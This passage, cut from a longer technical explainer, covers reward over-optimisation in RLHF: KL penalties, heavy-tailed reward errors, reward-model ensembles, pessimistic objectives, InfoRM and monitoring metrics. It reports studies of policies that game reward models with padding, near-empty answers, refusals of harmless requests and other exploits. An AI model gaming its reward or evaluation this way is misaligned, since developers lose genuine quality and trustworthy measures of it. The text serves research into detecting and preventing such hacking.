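$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi} - 1.$$

*A Comedy of Estimators* also classes its gradient as biased, though training with it was stable. For a one-token response sampled from the current policy, the gradient on average reduces $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which is the usual penalty with the two distributions swapped. This penalises the policy much less for making a rare response common. In the earlier example with $\beta = 1$ and unstandardised scores, the best policy under the swapped penalty would produce the exploit 50% of the time, compared with 0.07% under the usual one. *On a few pitfalls* found little practical difference between the two penalties, but its runs stayed at low KL, where the two are nearly equal. It suggests that the difference could grow in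 longer runs.

### What happened when researchers varied β

Ono and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts with $\beta$ set to 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, and used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to judge the results. At 0.001, gold reward collapsed both with Dr.GRPO and with their own method, which gives less weight to responses whose advantage would change sign after a small change to the reward model.

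At a KL coefficient of 0.01, the gold model rated the Dr.GRPO policy's summaries above human-written ones 21% of the time, compared with 16% for the starting model and 60% for the policy trained with the new method. Dr.GRPO's gold reward had peaked at a KL of about 100 nats and then fallen, so even this coefficient, the largest in the sweep, did not prevent over-optimisation. The experiment does not show whether a larger coefficient would have prevented it, or how much it would have reduced the gains.

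Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, found a threshold with a different kind of reward. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 models to make fewer factual errors. A language model compared each response with retrieved web pages and gave it a reward of 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. With $\beta = 0.001$, the policy learned to give very short, uninformative answers, which contain few errors because they contain few claims. Its win rate fell on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers to general requests. Raising $\beta$ to 0.003 prevented this and kept most of the improvement in accuracy.

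They argue that an all-or-nothing reward inherently resists reward hacking, but this result counts against that claim. The hack required no error by the checker, because a nearly empty answer contradicts nothing. However, shorter answers were not always worse. In the main run with the 8-billion-parameter model, the number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

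That run used the same coefficient, 0.001, that failed in the other experiment, yet its AlpacaEval win rate fell only from 54.7% to 53.9%. For their 4-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues chose 0.003. They also stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of their general benchmarks, so the coefficient may not fully explain the result. Even with the same reward and algorithm, a value of $\beta$ that works in one run may be too low in another.

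## Whether a KL penalty is enough, and what else helps

The case for a KL penalty is that it keeps the policy close to the kind of text that raters compared, where the reward model's scores are most trustworthy. Wang and colleagues, in their paper on robust regret, express this argument as an inequality. If $e$ is the reward model's error, as before, then for any positive number $\lambda$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\exp(\lambda e)\big]\Big).$$

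The bound is stated for the absolute size of the error, but it also holds for the signed error. The second term depends only on the reference policy and the reward model, so it stays fixed during a run, and only the KL can grow. If the errors on the reference policy's responses are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best choice of $\lambda$ gives a limit of $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ on the average error. At 0.5 nats, the reward model overrates the policy's responses by at most 1 point on average, and at 8 nats by at most 4.

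The inequality limits how misleading the proxy reward can be, but true reward could still rise or fall within that limit. If the reward model makes enough extreme errors, the average of $\exp(\lambda e)$ is infinite and the inequality provides no limit.

### The penalty as early stopping

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* tests the KL penalty directly, using PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size with several KL coefficients. Gold reward depended only on the KL the policy had reached, so at any given KL a penalised policy was no better than an unpenalised one. A larger coefficient made gold reward level off sooner, much like stopping an unpenalised run early.

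At the same KL, penalised policies had higher proxy rewards than unpenalised ones but the same gold rewards, so the gap between proxy and gold reward was wider. The penalty may raise proxy reward by pushing the policy towards the tilted distribution, which has the highest proxy reward available at its KL. Because of the wider gap, the researchers set the penalty to zero in all their other RL experiments.

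Even in those runs, PPO's clipping indirectly slowed the growth of KL from the reference. The researchers did not know why this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

The early-stopping result is consistent with the finding that policies exploit the reward model more when the KL coefficient is low, because a low coefficient lets a run move further along the same curve of gold reward against KL. Suppose gold reward follows the fitted RL formula and peaks at 20 nats. If a high coefficient holds one run at 10 nats, that run achieves 95% of the maximum gain. If a low coefficient lets another run drift to 80 nats, it ends with only 61%. The second policy exploits the reward model much more, but it was just as good as the first when it passed through 10 nats.

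If this holds generally, a developer who saves checkpoints and has a reliable way to find the best one doesn't need the penalty. But most developers have no gold model, and with a penalty the exact stopping point matters less, because the KL levels off instead of rising with every step. They still have to choose the penalty coefficient, which is as hard as choosing when to stop.

Lambert writes in his textbook that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL, although the policy may need more training steps to reach that KL. If so, penalised runs would follow a better curve of gold reward against KL, whereas the OpenAI researchers found the same curve for every coefficient. Lambert cites no experiment, so the OpenAI result deserves more weight. But it comes from one policy size and one reward model size, and the researchers warn that it could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.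 *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also found different trade-offs between KL and gold reward when it loosened the constraint in different ways, so gold reward cannot depend on KL alone in every set-up.

### When a few extreme errors are enough

The penalty's theoretical limits depend on how often the reward model makes very large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, distinguish light-tailed from heavy-tailed rewards. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential, so that for every $s > 0$,

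$$\lim_{t\to\infty} e^{st}\,P(\text{reward} > t) = \infty.$$

A normal distribution is light-tailed. A power law, in which the probability of exceeding $t$ falls like $1/t^3$, is heavy-tailed.

If the reference policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, there is provably a policy with an average proxy reward as high as we like and a KL divergence from the reference policy as close to zero as we like. To construct one, we choose a very high score $t$ and make responses that score above $t$ more common, until they make up a share $5/t$ of the policy's output. These responses add about 5 points or more to the average score, however large $t$ is. The increase in KL divergence depends on how rare they were under the reference policy.

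| Score exceeded | Share of the policy's responses | KL if the reference share is $1/t^3$ | KL if the reference share is $e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.49 nats | 4.8 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.072 nats | 5.0 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.0012 nats | 5.0 nats |

As $t$ increases, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero with the power law, because extreme scores don't become rare quickly enough to prevent it. It stays near 5 nats with the exponential tail, where those scores become rare much faster.

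In the last row, 99.995% of the policy's responses are the same as before. If the extreme scores are errors, true reward hardly changes, even though average proxy reward has risen by at least 5 points. No value of $\beta$ rules out such policies, because they incur almost no penalty.

Light-tailed errors can lead to the opposite result. If true reward and error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and true reward has no upper limit, then Kwa and colleagues prove that the best policy's true reward grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. The tilting formula explains why. With a reward weight of 1, it multiplies each response's probability by

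$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r^* + e}{\beta}\right) = \exp\!\left(\frac{r^*}{\beta}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{e}{\beta}\right).$$

If $r^*$ and $e$ are independent, the second factor changes the distribution of error but not the distribution of true reward. True reward therefore rises just as it would with a perfect reward model, but the KL is larger than it needs to be. If true reward and error are normal with equal variances, half of the KL comes from selecting for error.

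Kwa and colleagues also modelled optimisation as keeping only the responses that score above a threshold. Under slightly stronger assumptions about the tails, heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors again had these opposite effects, so the difference is not specific to KL.

#### The independence assumption

The reassuring result depends on the error being independent of true reward, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate this assumption. To show how easily the result can fail, they give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of true reward. True reward follows a standard normal distribution. Responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other responses are scored exactly right.

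A response can then score 5 because it really is that good, which happens once in about 3.5 million. A response with a true reward of 0 scores at least 5 by error about 0.6% of the time. The highest scores therefore go almost entirely to mediocre responses, and the average true reward of the selected responses never rises above about 1, however high the threshold. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but it works out at 1. Either way, it doesn't keep growing.)

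#### Whether training would find such policies

The heavy-tail theorem shows that harmful low-KL policies exist, but not that reinforcement learning would produce them. Kwa and colleagues point out that many other kinds of policy also have high rewards, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think proxy reward and KL would more likely grow together, in which case true reward could also rise. The harmful policies would also be hard to find by sampling. Under the power law in the table, the reference policy exceeds a score of 1,000 once in a billion responses, so a run that samples two million would probably never produce one.

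Kwa and colleagues are more worried about controllers that hold KL at a fixed target. Suppose a policy can raise its average proxy reward by writing better answers, by exploiting the reward model more often, or by making its exploits more extreme. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, more extreme exploits add little KL, while better answers use up the KL that the target allows. They think true reward would then probably end up close to its starting level, but they argue this from a simplified model and have not proved it.

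They also examined two open reward models to see which kind of tail is realistic. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normally distributed, as did a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor stand-in for what a policy writes. A search for text with extreme scores found nothing that scored highly enough, given how improbable it was, to make a policy that produced it worthwhile.

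These results suggest that a heavy tail is not the usual cause of over-optimisation. However, a sample of 16,000 gives little information about responses that occur once in a million. The researchers also measured the tail of the scores, not of the errors, although they think heavy-tailed errors would rarely leave the scores light-tailed.

If the errors are light-tailed, over-optimisation needs another explanation, because light-tailed errors that are independent of true reward would not cause it. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and true reward are dependent, so that features which earn undeserved points, such as padding in a long answer, also make a response worse. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, while the open ones do not.

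### Training with no penalty at all

In 2025, two open recipes for training reasoning models, DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, left out the KL penalty and still produced strong results in mathematics. Both rewarded the model mainly for matching the known final answer. DAPO argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning. Leaving it out also saves memory and computation, because the reference model no longer has to run during training.

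These runs are good evidence that a large KL does no harm in itself, but they are little help in judging whether developers can safely drop the penalty when they train against a reward model. Unlike a typical learned reward, a rule that checks an answer doesn't extrapolate from past comparisons, so it doesn't become less reliable as the policy moves away from the reference. It also can't overrate a response by more than 1 point, because its score is either 0 or 1.

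The gold-model runs with the KL penalty set to zero used learned rewards, as did Wang and colleagues' PPO and GRPO runs. In both sets of runs, gold reward rose and then fell.

### Ensembles of reward models

If the penalty only determines how far a run goes along its curve, a better curve requires a better reward signal. One way to get one is to train several reward models and lower the reward for responses on which they disagree.

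Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random starting weights of the output layers and the order of the training comparisons. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
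|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Exploit that fools one model | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Exploit that fools all five | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The mean still ranks the first exploit above the good answer, while the two conservative rules do not. None of the rules helps against the second exploit.

Coste and colleagues tested the ensembles on a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and scored its outputs with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In their more realistic setting, they flipped 25% of the training labels, because human raters often disagree. With best-of-$n$ sampling up to $n = 12{,}500$, neither conservative rule led to over-optimisation, but averaging did when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, the ensembles' final gold reward was up to about 75% higher than the average for a single reward model.

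In PPO runs of 3,000 steps with no KL penalty, the conservative ensembles reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of just 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. With noisy labels and a single reward model, preventing it took a coefficient of 0.2, and final gold reward was much lower. We would expect this loss if the penalty stopped the policy well short of the peak in gold reward. An ensemble can move that peak further from the initial policy, so a weaker penalty is enough.

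The researchers also tracked how much the five models disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance of the models' scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on their mean score, but by only about 20% when the reward was the mean minus some of the variance. This suggests that the policy trained on the mean was finding responses that only some of the models overrated. Ensembles of four and five models performed similarly in most cases, so larger ones would add little.

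*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) also found that ensembles were better than single reward models, but its conclusion was more cautious. All the models in an ensemble sometimes made similar errors, which the policy still learned to exploit. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, as in Coste and colleagues' work. But pretraining several models takes far more compute, and even these ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking.

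The two papers describe the same mechanism and differ mainly in their assessment of how much it can help. Disagreement between the models reveals errors that come from chance, such as the order of the training data. But if raters prefer longer answers even when the extra length adds nothing, all five models can learn that preference from the same comparisons, and their scores will agree. Coste and colleagues' set-up may have made ensembles look better than they would with human data, because the label noise was random and the gold model supplied both the original labels and the final scores. The set-up could not have exposed a bias in the gold model itself.

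### Bounded and pessimistic rewards

Developers can also limit how much a policy gains from a single scoring error by passing each score through a function with a maximum, such as the logistic function $\sigma$. An ordinary response that scores 1 then gets 0.73, and an exploit that scores 400 gets 1.00, so its lead shrinks from 399 points to 0.27. According to Kwa and colleagues, a bounded reward rules out the extreme low-KL policies described above. The limit has to apply to each response's score. Limiting only the average score would make matters worse under heavy tails, because a policy could reach the maximum at almost no KL, and better answers would then earn no additional reward.

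Bounding the scores keeps their order, so an exploit that outscored a good answer still outscores it. Bounding also makes less difference under GRPO, which already standardises the scores within each group.

Bounding the reward can also misrepresent the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program whose profits are heavy-tailed. With a bounded reward, a large loss and a ruinous one would score the same. This matters less for a reward model, whose units are arbitrary, but a bound still removes real differences between good and excellent answers.

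Pessimistic methods instead assume that the scores could be wrong by some amount and train the policy to do well anyway. Wang and colleagues compare two versions, both with an error budget $\delta$, the total amount by which the scores for one prompt might be wrong. Write $\pi_i$ for the policy's probability of response $i$ and $\hat r_i$ for its score. Worst-case optimisation maximises the lowest average reward consistent with the budget:

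$$\sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i - \delta \max_i \pi_i.$$

The adversary in this calculation subtracts its whole budget from the reward for the policy's most common response, so spreading probability across responses reduces the policy's loss. The penalty for concentrating on one response is the same whether or not that response scores highest.

The version that Wang and colleagues propose minimises regret, which is the difference between the policy's reward and the best reward that any policy could have obtained if the true scores had been known. Apart from a constant, it maximises

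$$\sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i - \max_i\,(\hat r_i - \delta \pi_i).$$

The earlier three-response example shows the difference. The reward model scored the padded answer 2, the concise one 1 and the gibberish −3. With $\delta = 2$, worst-case optimisation gives the padded and concise answers 50% each, while the regret version gives them 75% and 25%. Ordinary training would end up giving the padded answer 100%.

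Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks the responses correctly, the regret version achieves at least as much true reward as the worst-case version. In this example the proxy ranks the top two responses incorrectly, and the true reward is 1.5 under the worst-case version and 1.25 under the regret version. The best amount of pessimism therefore depends on how often the reward model misranks high-scoring responses, which developers don't know.

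The regret version adds a bonus to certain scores within each GRPO group and needs little extra computation. Wang and colleagues increase the error budget as KL grows because they expect the scores to become less reliable further from the reference. KL therefore determines how much reward-model error the method allows for, but the loss contains no KL penalty.

### Filtering out irrelevant features

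A reward model can only reward padding or flattery if it represents those features. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to remove such features with an information bottleneck. Their reward model, InfoRM, converts a response into a short, noisy vector and calculates the score from that vector alone. Training rewards InfoRM for predicting the raters' choices and penalises it for storing other information about the response, so the vector should leave out features that do not help predict preferences. In practice, the penalty is a KL divergence between the distribution of the vector and a fixed normal distribution, which is unrelated to the policy's KL from its reference.

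The vector also provides an alternative to the usual KL penalty. Miao and colleagues calculate the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the vectors for the reference policy's responses. During training, they subtract from the score a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance of each new response's vector $s$:

$$\sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}.$$

In one dimension, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. The ordinary KL penalty penalises any change in token probabilities, even a harmless change of wording. The latent-space penalty applies only to changes that alter the vector, so the policy can reword its answers more freely. Miao and colleagues prove that within this space the latent-space penalty is equivalent to a form of pessimism, because it lowers the rewards of responses in sparsely populated regions. They also use the distance to flag suspicious responses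 during training.

The experiments trained four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and used GPT-4 to compare the responses. On helpfulness prompts with Llama2-7B, the policy trained with InfoRM and no penalty won 64.4% of comparisons against one trained with a standard reward model and a KL penalty, and lost 9.9%. Against a policy trained with the ensemble that takes the lowest score, it won 44.0% and lost 17.7%.

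The filter was less successful on prompts that test whether a model avoids harmful answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, the InfoRM policy won 29.7% of comparisons against the policy trained with the standard reward model and a KL penalty, and lost 37.8%. Adding the latent-space penalty changed this to 33.9% wins and 27.1% losses. So even with a reward model designed to resist exploitation, constraining the policy helped, and on these prompts an ordinary KL penalty helped more than the better reward model did.

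The bottleneck keeps or discards information based on its relevance to the raters' choices, not to quality. If raters consistently favour confident answers, confidence predicts their choices, so InfoRM's training favours keeping it. GPT-4 may share some of these preferences, in which case its verdicts would not reveal the problem.

### A side-by-side test

Wang and colleagues compared several of these methods on the same 0.5-billion-parameter policy, with no KL penalty in the loss. The table gives each method's highest gain in gold reward over the starting policy, averaged over five seeds.

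| Method | Peak gold reward | KL at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 33 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 36 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 45 |
| Worst-case pessimism | 0.79 | 33 |
| Regret-based pessimism | 1.43 | 32 |

Most of the remedies did worse than doing nothing, which seems to conflict with the results their inventors report. Part of the difference comes from the measure. Coste and colleagues compared gold reward at the end of training, where preventing a fall counts as a gain. Comparing peaks assumes that the developer stops every run at the ideal moment, so a method that only slows the fall shows no benefit. The test of InfoRM also used the reward model without the latent-space penalty.

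The result for regret-based pessimism also calls for some caution, because it comes from the method's inventors. They used a stronger gold reward model to estimate the initial error budget and choose the other settings, but most developers have no such model. No method eliminated over-optimisation, and Wang and colleagues note that all of them can deteriorate once the policy drifts too far. The benchmark suggests that a remedy tested with one policy and reward model may not help with another.

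### Fresh labels

All of these methods use only comparisons collected before training began. Iterated RLHF instead collects new ones as the policy changes. In each round, people compare the current policy's responses, the developers refit the reward model, and training resumes. An exploit that has become common will appear in the new comparisons, where raters can mark it down.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* predicts the benefit from its fitted RL curve. Suppose a policy covers a total distance $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ in $k$ equal rounds. Each round covers $d/k$ and, if every round follows the same curve, gains $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta \ln (d/k))$. (As in the earlier curves, $\beta$ is a fitted constant and not the KL coefficient.) Adding up the $k$ rounds gives

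$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k).$$

Covering the same distance in $k$ rounds therefore adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the gain from a single round. With the invented values used earlier, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, a single round peaks at about 20 nats with a gain of 1.8, and four rounds would add 2.5. New labels offset only the losses that $\beta$ describes, so they don't reduce the regressional effect, which lowers $\alpha$.

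This prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Taken literally, the formula means that $k$ rounds multiply the maximum gain by $k$ and the KL at the peak by $k^2$. Four rounds would give a maximum gain of 7.2 standard deviations at about 320 nats, and a hundred rounds would give an absurd 179 standard deviations. The researchers expected the formula to fail once each round became too short, but did not know at what point.

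Wolf and colleagues' four-round experiment tests the idea. Over-optimisation shrank with each round, as the formula suggests, but so did the gains in gold reward. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ had stayed constant, each round of the same length would have added as much gold reward as the one before.

The starting point of each round also mattered. Restarting from the reference policy every time was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies started from other points often failed to recover from over-optimisation in an early round. The formula assumes that each round builds on the last and starts again from the beginning of the curve, which may not hold for a policy that has already learned an exploit. Developers who use iterated RLHF therefore still need to stop each round before the policy over-optimises.

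Even then, new labels can correct only the errors that raters notice. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, every new reward model will learn the same preference.

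## Why average reward misleads, and what its distribution shows

Whatever remedies developers use, they still have to decide when to stop training, and average proxy reward is the easiest curve to watch. Since proxy reward is true reward plus the reward model's error, the change between any two checkpoints is

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[\hat r] = \Delta\,\mathbb{E}[r^*] + \Delta\,\mathbb{E}[e].$$

Training increases both terms on the right wherever it can, but the training log contains only their sum. A rise of 0.5 could be a true gain of 0.5 with no change in error, or a true loss of 1.5 with an increase of 2 in error. Scoring more responses makes the estimate of the sum more precise but does not separate the two terms.

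### How the average rises without better answers

Some changes to the answers themselves raise the error term. If the reward model overrates length, tidy formatting or flattery, the policy can earn more reward by adding them to answers that are otherwise no better. This can raise the reward slightly on nearly every prompt at once.

The average can also rise without any change in the policy if the mix of prompts changes. Suppose the policy averages 2 points on easy prompts and 0 on hard ones. A batch with equal numbers of each averages 1.0, and a batch with 70% easy prompts averages 1.4. Even when prompts are equally difficult, changing the mix can move the average because the reward model's scores include an arbitrary constant that differs between prompts. Developers can avoid this by scoring every checkpoint on one fixed set of prompts.

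A few very high scores can also raise the average. If 1% of responses gain 50 points and the rest stay the same, the average rises by 0.5.

What a rising average means also depends on which average the program logs. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025), a practitioner's guide to monitoring, lists the metrics in TRL, an open-source training library. For PPO, TRL logs the reward model's raw score and, separately, that score minus the KL penalty. The second figure can rise simply because KL has fallen. For GRPO, the main reward metric is the weighted total of all the rewards, so it can rise because more responses follow a required format, even if their content is no better.

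### An exploit on a fifth of the prompts

In an invented example, a policy improves slightly on 80% of prompts and learns an exploit that works on the other 20%.

| Prompts | Share | Change in proxy reward | Change in true reward | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Exploited | 20% | +3.0 | −1.5 | +4.5 |
| Average over all prompts | 100% | +0.76 | −0.22 | +0.98 |

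Average proxy reward rises by 0.76 while average true reward falls by 0.22. The exploited prompts account for 0.60 of the 0.76 increase. The median change in proxy reward is 0.2, so the average change is almost four times the change on a typical prompt.

The median is not a safe replacement for the average, because it doesn't reflect how far true reward falls on the exploited prompts. It would still be 0.2 if true reward on those prompts had fallen by 10. The gap between the average and the median is more informative, since it shows that a minority of prompts produced most of the gain. But the gap would be the same if the policy had really learned to answer those prompts much better.

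These figures compare each prompt's score with its own score at an earlier checkpoint. Comparing the pooled scores from the two checkpoints blurs the pattern. If the earlier scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the exploit were equally likely to work on prompts with high and low scores, the pooled median would rise by 0.51 instead of 0.2, because many exploited responses would jump from below the old median to above it. The 10th percentile would rise by 0.33 and the 90th by 1.74. The exploit would still be visible, but the ordinary prompts would seem to have improved more than they did.

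### Reward and ability in real training runs

DeepSeek's developers saw reward and ability diverge while developing their reasoning model R1. According to the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the last stage of reinforcement learning took 1,700 steps, and the developers used preference rewards only in the final 400. They had found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, plots an example in which the helpfulness reward model's score trends upwards during training while the policy's success on programming problems from the competition site Codeforces declines.

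The developers trained this reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier DeepSeek model had judged each pair four times, with the order of the responses randomised. The developers discarded pairs whose scores differed only slightly. They also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset, so length bias is a less likely explanation than usual, although the policy could have exploited many other features.

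The plot shows that a rising reward doesn't guarantee ability, but it doesn't quite establish over-optimisation. Establishing that would require measuring true reward on the prompts that the reward model scored, but the helpfulness data contained only non-reasoning questions. The policy might have answered those questions better while its programming skills declined. The supplement attributes the decline to reward hacking without testing this alternative, and it shows only one run.

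A benchmark score can fall because of a change that the developers want. R1's early versions mixed English and Chinese in their reasoning, so the developers added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language. When they tested this reward on a smaller model, it kept the language consistent but slightly lowered the score on a coding benchmark. They used the reward anyway because people find the output more readable.

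In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra call the general problem objective mismatch. The reward model learns to predict preferences, the policy learns to score well with the reward model, and evaluators then test the policy on something else, such as exam questions or conversations with users. Success at one does not guarantee success at the next. Lambert and Calandra write that reinforcement learning engineers commonly assume a model is improving as long as its reward is rising, but that nobody has proved the link between reward and later evaluations.

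*The Alignment Ceiling* also points out that developers spend extra computation searching for stable runs with rising reward, which makes a mismatch more likely. As with best-of-$n$, a developer who trains ten policies and keeps the one with the highest average reward is selecting partly for error. *The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper and does not measure the size of these effects.

*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares PPO runs with various protections against reward hacking. For each run, it reports the gold reward and the gap between proxy and gold, which add up to the proxy reward.

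| Training method | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with no added protection | 5.38 | 3.52 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 5.20 | 3.78 |
| PPO with a length penalty | 5.17 | 3.85 |
| InfoRM | 5.03 | 3.95 |
| Penalty on features linked to hacking | 4.79 | 4.38 |

Choosing the policy with the highest average proxy reward would mean choosing the worst one. Part of this reversal is by design, since each protection deliberately gives up some proxy reward. Average reward is clearly unsuitable for comparing different methods, although that is a common use of it. Among runs with the same method, a higher proxy reward isn't necessarily a bad sign. The last row is one of the paper's own methods, so its lead deserves some caution.

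Beigi and colleagues also tested whether exploits can be detected from their scores, using three kinds of hacking: a synthetic proxy, a bias towards length, and refusals of harmless requests. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen exploit ranks above a randomly chosen normal response. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Proxy reward alone achieved between 0.68 and 0.72, which is weak, especially because they defined hacked examples partly by their high proxy reward. Simple heuristics reached 0.79 for the length bias but only 0.58 and 0.63 for the other two.

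### What to plot besides the average

#### Percentiles and the highest scores

The training program already has a score for every response, so logging the 10th, 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles takes very little extra computation. TRL's GRPO metrics, as von Csefalvay lists them, include the average and standard deviation of reward but no percentiles. An exploit that works on only some prompts widens the gap between the upper percentiles and the median, as in the 80/20 example. The gap can also widen when the policy has just learned to solve a type of problem it used to fail.

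Comparing the current policy's highest scores with the reference policy's also helps. If none of 10,000 reference responses scored above 4 and the current policy often scores 6, the reward model may be scoring text unlike anything that raters compared. However, a successful policy should also write better answers than the reference policy's best ones. Reading the fifty highest-scoring responses is a quick next step, although it may miss exploits that look as ordinary as those Mahmoud and colleagues found.

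#### Spread within a prompt

When a policy writes several responses to the same prompt, an exploit first appears in only a few of them. If it adds $\Delta$ points and appears in a share $p$ of the responses, the variance of the scores for that prompt becomes

$$\sigma^2 + p(1-p)\Delta^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance without the exploit, assuming that the exploit is equally likely in better and worse responses. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\Delta = 3$, the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.35 when 10% of responses contain the exploit, and to 1.80 at 50%. It then falls back to 1 as the exploit becomes universal. A temporary rise in spread is therefore a possible warning, and developers will miss it if they look only at the first and last checkpoints. In the rubric experiments with planted features, exploits usually spread widely within 100 steps of taking hold.

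A useful new skill spreads through a policy's responses in the same way, so it causes the same temporary rise in standard deviation. A lasting fall is also ambiguous, because the policy may have settled on a single high-scoring template or may have stopped giving bad answers. Developers should also check which standard deviation their program reports. TRL can calculate it within each group of responses or over the whole batch, and the batch figure also includes differences between prompts.

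#### Results by type of prompt

If the exploited 20% of prompts in the example were all medical questions, a separate reward curve for medical questions would rise by 3.0, while the curve for the rest would rise by 0.2. Results can also differ by prompt type in real runs. Miao and colleagues trained policies on an even mix of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. With their InfoRM reward model and no penalty, win rates held up on the helpfulness prompts but declined late in training on the harmlessness prompts. An average over both could hide such a decline.

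A large rise in reward on one type of prompt may also mean that the starting policy was worst at that type and had the most to learn. Separate curves help little if the exploit works equally well on every type, or if the prompts it works on are spread across the developers' categories.

#### Reward against length

Developers can estimate how much of a gain in reward is associated with longer answers. Suppose that, among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt, reward is 0.5 points higher for every extra 100 words. If the trained policy's answers are 120 words longer on average, the added length would predict a rise of 0.6 points. If the actual rise is 0.76 points, length doesn't account for the remaining 0.16.

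This calculation suggests that the policy is padding its answers, but it can't distinguish padding from useful detail. Stiennon and colleagues found both a length bias in their reward model and a real benefit from longer summaries. von Csefalvay recommends recording the starting model's lengths before training and investigating any change of more than 30% in the average or 50% in the variance. He gives no experiment to support these thresholds, so they are best treated as rules of thumb. He also suggests tracking how many responses reach the maximum length, because those are cut off.

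#### Disagreement with a second reward model

Developers can also score responses with a second reward model that isn't used to train the policy, as Bai and colleagues did. After standardising each model's scores using the reference policy's responses, developers can plot the difference between the two scores for each response, as well as the average difference.

In the 80/20 example, a second reward model with no errors would show a gain of 0.1 on the ordinary prompts and a loss of 1.5 on the exploited ones. A real second model may share the first one's errors, and then their scores will agree. The scores can also diverge while true reward is still improving, because training selects for responses that the first model overrates. The second model may also be less accurate than the first and score a real improvement too low. A falling second score is therefore a more serious sign than one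 that rises more slowly than the first.

### Counting outliers in a reward model's internal space

Miao and colleagues developed a statistic based on the vector InfoRM computes for each response, rather than on the response's score. They call it the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), although it is the share of a policy's responses that look like outliers. They calculate it as follows.

1. For each of the current policy's responses, they take the Mahalanobis distance from the reference policy's average vector, as in their latent-space penalty, and square it to get $d^2$.
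2. They work out how likely a reference response would be to lie at least that far from the average. If the probability is below a threshold, such as 1%, they flag the response.
3. MOP is the number of flagged responses divided by the total.

Step 2 assumes that the reference vectors follow a multivariate normal distribution, in which case $d^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per dimension. With two dimensions, the 1% threshold is $d^2 = 9.2$, or a distance of about 3.0. With 100 dimensions it is about 136, or a distance of 11.7, because small deviations in many dimensions add up. The threshold would flag about 1% of the reference policy's own responses by chance, so an MOP of 1% is not unusual, but 30% indicates a large shift.

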